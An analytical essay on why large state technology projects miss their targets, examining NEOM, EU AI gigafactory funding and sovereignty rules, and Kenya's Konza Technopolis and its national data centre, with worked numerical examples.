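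In *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, Ika, Pinto and Love (2022) argue that both principles help explain how projects turn out, and they helped introduce a new one, the Fifth Hand, that allows for both. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* applies it to a project at the Danish tax authority. A forecaster can accept that both patterns occur and still start from the more common one, in which costs rise and benefits fall short.

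### What a leader gains from a large number

Governments have political reasons to set high targets. A minister who promises in 2027 to build a technology city by 2037 gets the publicity at once and will probably have left office before the deadline, so a successor has to explain any delay. If the successor comes from another party, blaming the previous government is easier than rescuing its project. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors noted in 2002 that the penalties for over-optimism are generally insignificant, and they are even smaller for a minister who has left office.

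A head of government who promises 100,000 accelerators may also earn more attention than one who promises 8,000, and neither has to pay for them that year. A round number is a small warning sign that the target was not calculated from the available power, floor space and money, since such a calculation would rarely come to exactly 100,000. But officials also round honest estimates. The architect Jean Nouvel describes a similar problem with building budgets in France, where the official figure is often the sum that politicians were willing to release. In three cases out of four, he says, it "does not correspond to anything in technical terms".

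Power may also make leaders sincerely more optimistic. Flyvbjerg cites experiments in which people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and argues that powerful people sometimes keep experts out of important meetings. A leader can therefore believe in a target that the staff know is impossible.

### NEOM and The Line

Saudi Arabia launched NEOM in 2017 as the centrepiece of Vision 2030, its programme to reduce dependence on oil. The site, on the Red Sea coast, is roughly the size of Belgium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the de facto ruler, chairs the project, and the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund, owns it. Its most famous part was The Line, planned as two parallel skyscrapers running 170 kilometres through the desert. NEOM was originally projected to cost $500 billion, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia hits reset on NEOM*.

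NEOM's executives at one point expected 1.5 million residents by 2030. In 2024 they reduced this to 300,000, and Martin (2026), in *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, reports that the target is now at most 100,000. The planned length of The Line had also fallen by 2025 to 2.4 kilometres, or 1.4 per cent of the original, according to DW's *Saudi Arabia reshapes Vision 2030 around new priorities* (2026).

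NEOM is also a rare case in which managers' internal figures have become public. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained a report of about 100 pages to NEOM's board, which several other outlets have summarised. Auditors found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of the finances by some managers, with help from the consulting firm McKinsey. When costs at Trojena, NEOM's planned ski resort, rose by $10 billion, executives responded by raising the income they expected, according to Xataka On, a technology site. The projected price of one boutique hotel rose from $489 to $1,866 a night. A draft board presentation from 2023 put the cost of finishing NEOM by 2080 at $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.

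heise online's *Saudi Arabia* adds that managers hid problems and real costs from the crown prince, whose plans the *Journal* called fantastic. A NEOM spokeswoman disputed the newspaper's interpretation. If the auditors were right, this was strategic misrepresentation, but of an unusual kind, because the managers were misleading their own chairman to keep a project going after he had approved it. Their conduct does not explain the original targets. Mohammed bin Salman may have believed in those, and he does not fit the pattern of a leader who expects to be gone by the deadline, since he has remained in charge throughout.

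Money also ran short. Saudi Arabia was relying largely on oil revenue to fund a programme meant to reduce its dependence on oil, so weak oil prices left it with less to spend on the programme. The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia to scale back flagship NEOM project* (2026) cites subdued prices and tighter liquidity, at a time when the kingdom was also preparing for Expo 2030 and the 2034 football World Cup. The war with Iran then disrupted energy shipments. By the autumn of 2026 the finance ministry expected a wider deficit than before and a 3.6 per cent fall in GDP, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026).

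But the war cannot be the main cause, because the first big cut to the population target came in 2024. Martin reports that deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about feasibility forced a reassessment before the fighting began. With more money, the government might have hidden the problem for longer, but it could not have afforded $8.8 trillion at any plausible oil price.

Aiman al-Mudaifer, who replaced NEOM's longtime chief executive, began a strategic review in 2025. The Public Investment Fund suspended construction on The Line that September, and the review ended with further work postponed until after 2030 at the earliest. The Trojena resort will receive no new investment before then and has lost the 2029 Asian Winter Games to Almaty, Kazakhstan. Dezeen's *Multiple Neom construction contracts cancelled* lists terminated contracts for the resort's steel structure and three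 dams, and for a 12.5-kilometre tunnel for The Line. The fund's governor denied in April 2026 that the state had cancelled any projects. Six months later, two sources told Reuters that the state had indefinitely shelved the World Cup stadium planned for The Line.

Most of the continuing work is at Oxagon, NEOM's port and industrial zone, where the company plans to spend about $3 billion and is improving power and data connections to attract AI firms. In September 2026 the state-owned AI company Humain and its partner DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt data-centre campus there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). A month later Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the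 total planned capacity as 360 megawatts, with operations starting in phases from late 2027.

The data centres are a much more modest goal than a city for 1.5 million people, and builders have started work. But the published capacity figures already differ, and the 360-megawatt figure has no date for the last phase, only for the first, so forecasters cannot judge whether NEOM has completed its new plan on time.

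### Targets in national AI strategies

Many national AI strategies are even harder to check. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found 95 published by the end of 2025 and another 30 in preparation. Of the 74 they analysed by goals, methods and principles, 71 support national AI research and 68 call for ethical AI. Almost every government can claim to have met goals this broad, since funding a single university laboratory counts as support for research. They did not sort strategies by whether they include quantities, deadlines or budgets, so their figures cannot show how many governments have made promises that can be checked.

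Among the national AI strategies compared in *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), only those of Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico systematically use indicators, meaning measures for tracking progress. An indicator doesn't necessarily come with a target. A government can promise to count its AI graduates every year without saying how many it wants, or by when.

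A useful scorecard would record whether each target in a strategy has a quantity, a deadline and a budget, and whether anyone publishes the results. *Hungary and AI* (2025) compares Hungary and Singapore on deadlines and follow-up. Hungary's 2020 strategy set most of its deadlines between 2021 and 2023 and promised a review every two years. Five years later, the government had not carried out a formal review. Singapore seems to have managed its strategy better. Its 2019 strategy divided each objective into three phases leading to 2030, and the government published a successor in 2023, though most goals in the new strategy have no deadline.

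Hungary's deadlines have passed, so they are easy to check, but without the promised reviews outsiders have to establish the results themselves. Singapore's progress can still be judged against the dates in its 2019 phases. Comparisons with earlier plans will matter in more countries as governments replace them. Faveri and Bhasin found that by 2025 most major economies had updated their first AI strategies or were doing so, and the newer plans put more weight on access to computing power. Computing capacity is easy to measure, so a government that wants to be believed can publish the number of accelerators, the opening date and the money set aside.

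## Money that is announced but not committed

The published budget for a national AI plan may not show outsiders how much money the plan has. Announced totals often combine money that a parliament has approved with matching funds that other governments may add, investment that ministers hope companies will make, and money already promised under an earlier programme.

Suppose a government announces a $10 billion AI plan. Parliament has voted $1 billion. Ministers expect regional governments to match that and hope companies will invest $6 billion. The other $2 billion comes from a university research programme that began two years earlier.

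Each part can fail for its own reasons. A government can cut even money it has already approved when its revenue falls, and NEOM's dependence on oil income increased this risk. Matching funds depend on several treasuries, each with its own calendar. If the central government pays only as much as the regions do, a region that withdraws $200 million costs the plan $400 million. Companies invest only if they expect enough customers and can borrow, and borrowing became much harder in the 2008 financial crisis, while Masdar City was being built. The research money may arrive in full and still add nothing, because the universities would have received it anyway.

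Suppose the four parts have a 95, 70, 40 and 90 per cent chance of arriving, and each arrives in full or not at all. If the parts are independent, the chance that the whole $10 billion arrives is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 24 per cent. On average, $5.85 billion would arrive, of which $4.05 billion is new money. In practice the parts are linked. Private investors often wait for the public money, so a delay to $1 billion of public funding can hold up $6 billion of private investment.

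### From five sites to seven

When the EU announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025, it planned three to five sites with 100,000 chips each, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). BeBeez also reported that the money would come through InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Adding the gigafactory funding to the InvestAI total would therefore count the same money twice.

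The gigafactories' share was €20 billion. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* gives the planned split as 17 per cent from the European Commission, 17 per cent from EU countries and 66 per cent from industry. That is €3.4 billion from each public source and €13.2 billion from companies.

The Commission asked for expressions of interest by 20 June 2025 and received 76, from 16 countries. Ursula von der Leyen, its president, called the private sector's response "overwhelming" that September. The replies strongly suggested that many groups wanted to host a gigafactory, but they were weak evidence that companies would put up €13.2 billion, because an expression of interest is easy to submit and not binding. Most of the groups would have to merge or drop out, since the EU planned no more than five sites.

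On 30 July 2026 the EU opened the formal call for AI gigafactories, now for up to seven sites, with four planned to have at least 75,000 accelerators and three at least 100,000. Shelton (2026), in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*, puts the total at more than €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. The average per site rose only from €4 billion to €4.3 billion, so the announced total grew mainly because the number of sites did.

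### How much of the €30 billion is firm

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, manages the call. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide each project into a first phase and a later expansion. In the first phase, the EU offers €100 million for each of the four medium sites and €200 million for each of the three large ones, or €1 billion in all. For the expansion, it offers up to €400 million per medium site and €800 million per large site, or up to €4 billion in all. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution in both phases.

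| Part of the headline | Amount | Status | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1bn | Available in the current EU budget | Too few good bids, or no national match |
| Member states, first phase | €1bn | Depends on each state's formal commitment | National budget votes |
| EU, expansion | Up to €4bn | Indicative | The 2028–2034 EU budget |
| Member states, expansion | Up to €4bn | Indicative | Future national budgets, or no EU money to match |
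| Private investors | €20bn | Expected | Too few customers, or costly credit |

The firm EU money is about 3 per cent of the announced total, or 7 per cent with matching national funds. The framework contracts will legally bind the EU only to the first phase. The other €4 billion needs a new seven-year budget, a successor to EuroHPC JU and a separate financing decision. No public money had met the stricter test of a final investment decision by early December 2026, because EuroHPC JU had yet to choose a consortium.

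EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders, had already marked the first phase as "secured" and the second as only "foreseen". Some news reports made this distinction clearer than others. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, wrote that only about €1 billion was committed. On the same day, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* reported that nearly €10 billion in funding was available.

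The first phase also pays for much smaller sites. A medium site needs 25,000 accelerators to open, and a large one 40,000. The seven sites together would need 220,000, or 37 per cent of the 600,000 in the full plan. EuroHPC JU counts in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a site with newer, faster chips needs fewer. By the same measure, Germany's JUPITER already has about 24,000, so a medium gigafactory could open at roughly the size of Europe's largest existing AI machine.

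Even the firm €1 billion is a maximum. The EU pays the lower of a fixed amount and 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A medium site must spend €588 million on equipment to receive the full €100 million. If its builders spend only €400 million, the EU pays €68 million.

The 17 per cent rule probably also explains the €30 billion headline figure. The EU's maximum of €5 billion is 17 per cent of €29.4 billion, so consortia would have to spend roughly €30 billion to draw all of it. EuroHPC JU's estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site gives a similar total of €28 billion to €35 billion for seven sites. Either way, the headline figure is an estimate of what the sites would cost, not a sum of investors' pledges.

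### Matching funds and money with an expiry date

Germany has made one of the larger national pledges. In August 2026 the government raised its gigafactory funding by about €200 million to €1 billion, according to *Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf* (2026). That is exactly enough to match the EU's maximum for one large site across both phases.

Under the rules presented at the information session, each state had to choose between medium and large sites and tie its support to a particular host country. If states offer more than the EU contributes to a project, EuroHPC JU by default reduces their shares to match. Extra money pledged for a site in Germany therefore cannot fill a gap in Latvia, and the seven projects could be short of money even if national pledges totaled more than €5 billion.

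*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, a March 2026 letter from the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, said that several governments intended to pay their share of the gigafactory funding from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Governments had to contract that money by June 2026 and pay it out by August, but the gigafactory call opened only on 30 July. Unless the Commission relaxed the rules, as the Forum asked, the money expired before anyone could submit a bid. Had it been available in time, EU funds would have covered those governments' share as well as the EU's own.

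### The AI factories as a comparison

Notebookcheck's *The EU’s $34.6 billion AI factory plan aims to double compute capacity* reports that the Commission also earmarked €10 billion for an initial network of 13 smaller AI factories, which are computing centres attached to the EU's supercomputers. By June 2026, EuroHPC JU's information session put the investment at €2.6 billion, for 19 factories in 16 countries.

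The two figures may cover different things, so the gap may not be a shortfall. The same slides list €4.1 billion from three EU programmes as EuroHPC JU's budget. National contributions match that money, bringing the total to about €8.2 billion for supercomputers, quantum machines, research and AI factories. A €10 billion budget for AI factories alone would exceed that total, so the larger figure probably included other computing projects. Outsiders can trace about a quarter of the headline figure to the factories themselves.

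The EU has also given nearly the same total for different things. The $34.6 billion that Notebookcheck reported, about €30 billion, covered the AI factories plus €20 billion for gigafactories. The €30 billion figure from July 2026 is for gigafactories alone.

### Deadlines that moved

In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC JU planned to open the official call for AI gigafactories in the last quarter of that year, and Digital Watch reported that construction could begin as early as 2026. The regulation that allowed EuroHPC JU to support gigafactories took effect only on 20 January 2026, and the call opened six months later. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the deadline is 12 November 2026, with selection in early 2027 and operations within 18 months of selection.

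The deadline then changed twice within three weeks. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, 12 weeks after the original date, and kept 3 December for large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explained that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. For technical reasons, it also required bidders to resubmit any tender already in the system.

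The lack of offers three weeks before a deadline proves little, since bidders on large contracts often wait until the last days. The official reason for the second delay is more informative. A consortium cannot finish its financial plan until it knows how much its host country will pay, and according to the June slides, binding figures would come only six weeks before closing. The European AI Forum had warned in March that some countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets. Officials could have foreseen the delay, because national budget calendars are public.

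At least one group used the extra time. On 16 November, four days after the original deadline, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced that they would bid together. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia but had not yet chosen a fourth, in Sweden.

The delays so far are short compared with the life of a data centre, but they push back every later step. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing to open its first phase, so one that signs for a medium site in mid-2027 can open at the end of 2028 without breaking its contract. There is no date for installing the full 75,000 accelerators. The EU can award the expansion money only after 31 December 2027, and the consortium then has up to 12 months to install the rest. A forecaster should therefore judge the opening and the expansion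 separately.

### Buying computing time as a subsidy

A government can help a data centre by giving its builders money or by promising to become a customer. The 2025 draft slides made grants of up to 35 per cent of the cost of computing equipment the main option. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the 2026 regulation allowed either approach, and that the call uses promised purchases.

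The consortium borrows the money, builds the site and passes a technical audit. The EU and the member states then pay in regular instalments for five years, at a price fixed in advance, in return for a guaranteed share of the computing time. They act as an anchor customer, a buyer who commits early to enough capacity to help a project get financing.

A medium site receives €200 million in the first phase, half from the EU and half from member states, at €40 million a year. None of it arrives during construction, when the consortium needs almost €600 million for equipment and more for the building. If capital costs the consortium 10 per cent a year, construction takes 18 months and the payments come at the end of each year, the promise is worth about €131 million on the day of signing, €69 million less than a €200 million grant paid that day. But the public authorities pay nothing if the site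 never opens.

If public authorities pay the market price for computing time they need, the consortium's only subsidy is the guaranteed income, which usually lets it borrow at a lower interest rate. EuroHPC JU asks bidders for large discounts to recover part of that advantage. The authorities also risk paying for unused time, because they commit to buying it years before they know whether researchers and public offices will use it all.

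The guarantee covers only a small part of a site's output. Over five years, 25,000 accelerators can supply 25,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 1.095 billion accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, €200 million buys 100 million hours, or 9 per cent of that total. At €1 it buys 18 per cent. At either price, the consortium has to find other customers for more than four-fifths of its capacity, and the companies best able to buy that much are mostly American.

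### Are the sites still sovereign with American partners?

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control of the sites. Each bid must name a coordinator that EU entities or citizens control, with real power over the project. Core data must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. Yet companies from other OECD countries, including the United States, and from countries with certain technology agreements with the EU may join the consortia. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) describes this openness as a way to attract capital.

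The rules also make an exception for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. They can act as anchor customers and control the capacity they rent. The services they sell using that capacity may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, although EuroHPC JU still requires the site to screen their users.

The Commission bases its case for gigafactories on Europe's existing dependence on hyperscalers. In a report quoted by Shelton, it warns that this reliance "will continue to expose data to third-country access". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity". Quartz (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that gigafactories and AI factories together would more than double the bloc's AI computing capacity. EuroHPC JU concedes that the EU market might not meet all the sites' needs, and argues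 that large cloud companies can help them open early and cover their costs. It expects each site to run a European-controlled software system within four years of opening and encourages, but does not require, European chips. For now the Commission has letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

The European AI Forum wants gigafactories but asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position. It also asked for priority access for European start-ups, small firms and researchers. Otherwise, it argued, Europe would spend billions "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome". Open Future expects that the companies with enough demand to fill the sites will include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also doubts that European demand will necessarily take a form that needs sites this large.

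The final rules give the Forum part of what it wanted. A hyperscaler cannot control the coordinator, but it can belong to the consortium and rent much of the site. The Commission's safeguards are fairly strong if "sovereign" refers to legal control of the facility. If it refers to who supplies and uses the site, the critics have the better argument, at least for the early years, because the rules allow foreign customers to fill the site and foreign chips to run it.

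Stricter rules, however, would put more of the private €20 billion at risk. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) finds that only leading AI labs generate workloads as heavy as those the gigafactories aim to attract, and that Europe has just one such lab, Mistral. Excluding American companies would remove many of the customers whose contracts could make banks willing to lend. The EU could keep the exception and still let outsiders check its effect by publishing, each year, the share of each site's computing hours that goes to European users.

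## Building before the customers come

The EU's promise to buy computing time gives each gigafactory one customer before it opens. The planners of a new technology city often start with none. A software company wants to move to a place that already has engineers, engineers want several employers nearby, and schools and shops need families. Each would come if the others did, so nobody goes first, which economists call a coordination problem.

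Suppose 20 firms are considering plots in a new city. An office costs each firm $5 million to build and will earn $8 million over its life if at least 12 firms come, but only $1 million if fewer do. If all 20 came, each would gain $3 million. But a firm that puts the probability of enough others coming at p expects to earn 1 + 7p million dollars, which exceeds the cost only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If every firm puts the probability at 50 per cent, all 20 stay away.

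Governments usually respond by building first. If the state lays roads, pipes and power lines, cutting each firm's cost to $4 million, a firm needs only a 43 per cent chance that enough others will come, and all 20 build. But the state must spend its money before any firm has signed. The spending also works only if the firms were staying away because they doubted that others would come. If a firm would earn only $3 million from an office even in a full city, because the capital is a better place to do business, it still won't build at a cost of $4 million.

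### How a business park became a city

Konza began as a much smaller project. In 2008 the Kenyan government planned an ICT park of up to 1,000 acres near an export processing zone at Athi River, just outside Nairobi. New undersea cables were bringing cheap bandwidth to Kenya, and officials hoped to attract outsourcing companies. In October 2009 the government hired the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, to study the park and help find a private developer.

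IFC's *Kenya*, a project summary from December 2014, reports that in early 2010 the government bought 5,000 acres of undeveloped land at Konza, 60 kilometres south of Nairobi. The new site was so far from existing infrastructure that IFC thought the outsourcing park could survive only as part of a new city of about 35,000 people. Buying the land made the coordination problem much worse, because a park beside Nairobi could have drawn on the capital's workers, homes and schools, while at Konza all of these would have to be provided at the same time.

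IFC's team visited more than 20 large developers in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and India. By mid-2011 it favoured a first phase of 400 acres over five years, with at least 1.5 million square metres of buildings, which it thought necessary to bring homes, shops, colleges and offices together. It concluded that private developers would not come until the state had paid for the infrastructure. In November 2011 it warned the government that this meant spending nearly $700 million up front, with no guarantee that private demand would follow. The government went ahead because it considered Konza a nation-building project.

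Interest fell quickly even among companies that Kenya was offering to pay. Twenty-six consortia asked to manage the first phase, six qualified, and two submitted bids in May 2013. A group led by Tetra Tech, an American engineering firm, won with a bid of $25.6 million and signed a five-year contract in June 2014.

### What stands at Konza now

IFC expected the project to create 15,000 jobs and attract at least $500 million of private investment in its first five years, and to house 35,000 people within 20 years. Kenya had also aimed for 20,000 residents by 2020.

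| Target | Due | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 jobs | Mid-2019 | More than 3,500 direct jobs (August 2026) |
| 1.5 million square metres of buildings | Mid-2019 | Nine parcels under development (end of 2024) |
| 20,000 residents | 2020 | No count in the authority's August 2026 account |
| Phase One infrastructure | December 2022 | Handed over in May 2024, with two facilities unfinished in November 2025 |
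| 35,000 residents | 2034 | Not yet due |

The infrastructure was late because its funding was late. The Standard's *'Sleepy no more'* reports that the government secured part of the funding for the project's own offices in 2016 and signed the first infrastructure financing agreement, backed by Italy, in 2017. The contract was worth $391.9 million. According to Konza Technopolis Development Authority's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026), which includes the Auditor-General's findings, the contractor handed over the works in May 2024. Eighteen months later, auditors found that a transit hub and a security feature in the same contract were still incomplete.

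The jobs figure is 23 per cent of the target, seven years after the deadline. IFC's summary gives a lower forecast of 10,000 jobs for the first phase, and Konza has reached about a third of that. Most of the growth officials expect is in clothing. Business Daily's *Official Launch of Phase 1 Infrastructure and Smart City Facilities* (2025), a sponsored supplement, promised 10,000 jobs from December 2025 at an industrial development by Lucky DJX, a Chinese garment maker. Radio Generation's *Inside Konza Smart City* later quoted an official who expected the company to start with 3,000 workers and employ about 6,000 by the end of the year. Njaaga's *Konza targets 10,000 jobs as textile production begins* reported that 10,000 jobs was still a target when production started. Even if Lucky DJX hires all 6,000 and none of them are in the current total, Konza will have about 9,500 jobs, and most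 will not be in technology.

There is even less evidence of residents. In 2025 the authority's chief executive, John Paul Okwiri, expected the first 3,000 of 10,000 planned homes by December of that year. In August 2026 the authority was advertising a finished block of 28 furnished apartments, and its published list of achievements did not mention the 3,000 homes. The promised final population has grown to at least 240,000 in Business Daily's supplement, nearly seven times IFC's figure, but the supplement gives no date for reaching it. Because the new target has no date, Konza can miss only the old one under the definition of a stall.

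Public spending has been roughly on the scale that IFC predicted. The EastAfrican, a regional newspaper, reported that the state had spent about KSh90 billion ($696 million) by early 2025, although this includes flagship buildings as well as roads and pipes. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS) puts total investment in Konza, public and private, at KSh99.4 billion by the end of 2025. If the two figures cover the same things, private investors have contributed at most about KSh9.4 billion ($73 million), while IFC expected at least $500 million. But the figures may not cover the same things, because KNBS's total for the end of 2024 was only KSh83.5 billion, less than The EastAfrican's figure for the state alone.

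### Is Phase One mostly taken up?

The authority gives a more favourable account of the project. In Kenya News Agency's *Konza Technopolis records major progress as Silicon Savannah takes shape* (2026), its business development chief, Josephine Ndambuki, said that Phase One was complete and operating, that investors had committed to about 80 per cent of it, and that at least 30 companies were working there. President William Ruto formally opened the roads, substation, water plant and waste-water plant in October 2025. Two universities have buildings on the site, and a third, the Open University of Kenya, has its headquarters there.

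The Standard's *Investors take up 80pc of Konza city's phase one land for development* quotes Jerome Ochieng, an earlier principal secretary for ICT, as saying that investors had already taken more than 80 per cent of the first-phase parcels. The current figure of 80 per cent is therefore little changed, although the state has since finished the infrastructure that was supposed to persuade investors to build.

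Many of these investors have land but no building. Owili's *Cloud services push Konza City revenue to Ksh 252M* reports that Konza had 70 investors at the end of 2024 and nine parcels under development, one more than a year earlier. In 2025 the housing minister gave leaseholders an ultimatum to start work. Mwanaspoti's *Konza Technopolis revenue falls 20pc despite rising investment* reports that Konza had 78 investors by the end of that year, but new leases had fallen from 33 parcels to 21, and unleased parcels had risen to 78, partly because the authority had revoked some leases.

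These investors can hold a plot at little cost until their neighbours have built. The authority earned KSh49.9 million from leases in the year to June 2025, an average of about KSh640,000 ($4,900) for each of its 78 investors, and the leases last up to 90 years. An idle plot counts as committed but does not encourage anyone else to build. Revoking idle leases lowers the commitment figure but probably helps the city.

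Not all the tenants that have arrived at Konza bring people there. The Open University had more than 20,000 students by August 2026, but it teaches entirely online, so they can live anywhere. Kenya-AIST, the new postgraduate science university meant to be the anchor tenant, expected its first students in May 2025 but did not receive its charter until 2026. The private Riara University was preparing to admit its first students at Konza in September 2026.

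### How long should a new city take?

Ndambuki's main argument in allAfrica's *Building the Foundation for Kenya's Next Technopolis* (2026) is that successful technology cities have often taken 20 to 40 years. South Korea founded Daedeok in 1968, and by her account it became a recognised innovation cluster only in 2005. Malaysia's Cyberjaya needed more than two decades and a revival plan. Konza broke ground in 2013, so she thinks it is too early to judge it by patents and scientific papers.

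She is right that Konza could still succeed, but all her examples are places that succeeded. A forecaster also needs to know how failed cities looked at the same age. Suppose that 80 per cent of technology cities that eventually succeed are mostly empty after 13 years, and so are 95 per cent of those that fail. A forecaster who started with a 30 per cent chance of success should lower it to about 27 per cent after seeing a mostly empty city at that age. On these invented numbers, emptiness is only weak evidence of failure, but the fact that other cities succeeded after a long wait does not make Konza more likely to succeed.

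Daedeok's growth also took more than patience. According to Ndambuki, research institutes spent much of the 1970s moving there, and government and corporate laboratories expanded in the 1980s. Kenya's government could bring tenants to Konza in the same way, but that would bring only as many people as it is willing to employ there. No one promised a 40-year project in 2014. IFC's summary gave the first phase five years, and a project that needs more time than its planners asked for has still stalled.

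Ndambuki also calls a recent fall in revenue a cash-flow problem, concentrated in land leases. KNBS reported that Konza's revenue fell by 19.6 per cent, from KSh252.4 million in 2024 to KSh202.9 million in 2025, with lease income down from KSh76.1 million to KSh49.8 million because few investors took parcels in later phases. But the authority's audited accounts show lease income more than doubling, from KSh22.1 million in the year to June 2024 to KSh49.9 million the following year. KNBS's 2025 figures for leases and cloud services match the audited ones almost exactly, which suggests that the discrepancy concerns only the earlier year. Both sources show that income from cloud services fell.

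### Why investors have not built

Okwiri described the coordination problem to The Standard. "Many investors are waiting for each other," he said. One wants to build a school but sees no children, and another wants to put up a commercial building but sees no customers.

Laji Adoyo, an urban planning lecturer at Kenyatta University, gives a different explanation in the EastAfrican report that Zawya republished. He argues that investors doubt Konza's long-term returns, especially with Nairobi so close. If he is right, many firms would stay in the capital even if Konza were full, and more public building would not change their minds.

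Delay and a lack of ready premises explain some cases better than either theory. Two early prospects, the device assembler EADAK and Nia Fibre, set up elsewhere because Konza was late. Okwiri has also found that most investors would rather bring their machines to a finished building than build their own. This may be another form of the same caution, since a company can leave a rented warehouse more easily than one it has paid for.

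The authority's remedy is to build more. The original plan limited the state to roads and utilities and left buildings to private companies, but the state is now also backing homes and 16 warehouses, which Okwiri hoped to open by January 2026. If manufacturers rent the warehouses while the surrounding plots are still empty, the lack of buildings was the main obstacle. If the warehouses also stay empty, Adoyo's explanation becomes much more likely.

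Each new building moves more of the risk from investors to taxpayers. The authority signed a KSh1.44 billion contract for a conference centre that was due in April 2023. It extended the deadline five times, and auditors found in November 2025 that work had stopped. By August 2026 the structure was complete, but the authority was asking the treasury for more money to finish the interior.

Finished infrastructure also costs money before customers arrive. Once the authority took over the Phase One works, its yearly charge for depreciation, the value that assets lose with age, rose from KSh67 million to KSh1.6 billion. The authority's total costs for the year to June 2025 were about KSh2.66 billion. Tenants, cloud customers and other paying users brought in KSh248 million, or 9 per cent of those costs, including KSh45 million from a single conference. After government grants, the deficit was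 KSh1.98 billion. Auditors also found that only two of the site's seven boreholes worked.

### What the data centre needs to break even

Konza's national data centre is the part of the project that most resembles sovereign compute. Its $159.9 million contract with the Chinese company Huawei also covers traffic systems, cameras and 23,000 virtual desktops. Unlike the far larger data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 planned elsewhere in Kenya, it is already running and sells cloud services to ministries and private firms.

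In the year to June 2025 the data centre earned KSh126.8 million and cost KSh188.1 million to run, a loss of KSh61.3 million. A year earlier it had made a small profit, earning KSh151.6 million against costs of KSh134.9 million. The Auditor-General accepted the accounts as fair, but questioned whether the centre's pricing was sustainable and whether the investment was good value.

A data centre's staff, cooling and maintenance cost almost as much when it is half empty as when it is full. If these costs are fixed and prices stay the same, break-even use is current use times the ratio of costs to revenue. Costs here are 1.48 times revenue, so use has to rise by 48 per cent to break even.

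In 2025 customers were using 44 per cent of the cloud's processors and 76 per cent of its memory, calculated from KNBS figures for the share still free.

| Resource | In use, 2025 | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 44% | 65% |
| Memory | 76% | 113% |

The processors have plenty of spare capacity, but the memory would run out first. If customers rented all the memory at current prices, revenue would reach about KSh167 million, which is KSh21 million too little. The authority would have to raise prices by about 13 per cent, cut costs or install more memory. If each extra shilling earned also added 20 cents of cost, the required processor use would rise to 71 per cent.

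The storage figures show how official statistics on use can mislead. Ndambuki writes that storage use doubled in a year, and Mwanaspoti reports that it reached 50 per cent. But Owili, reporting the previous year's survey, describes the same series as storage still available, which was 25 per cent in 2024. *Kenya's Tech Sector Grew in 2025* (Sama, 2026) also reports that available storage more than doubled. Half the storage is in use on either reading, but if the series measures free space, the share in use fell from 75 to 50 per cent because the authority added disks faster than customers filled them.

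Adding customers may not be enough to cover the centre's running costs. The number of clients rose by 27.6 per cent to 171, but revenue fell because the average client paid about KSh740,000, down from KSh1.13 million. If all 171 had paid the earlier average, the centre would have earned KSh193 million and covered those costs.

KNBS blames unpaid bills for the fall in cloud revenue, but these should not reduce the recorded figure, because the authority's accounts are supposed to record income when it is earned. The list of money owed to the authority also includes no cloud customers. The Auditor-General found that some clients in the centre's customer records were missing from its revenue schedules. The authority may therefore be providing more computing than it charges for, and part of the loss may come from poor billing rather than empty servers. Many of the clients are public bodies, which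 can be slow to pay, so signing up more ministries could raise use without raising income.

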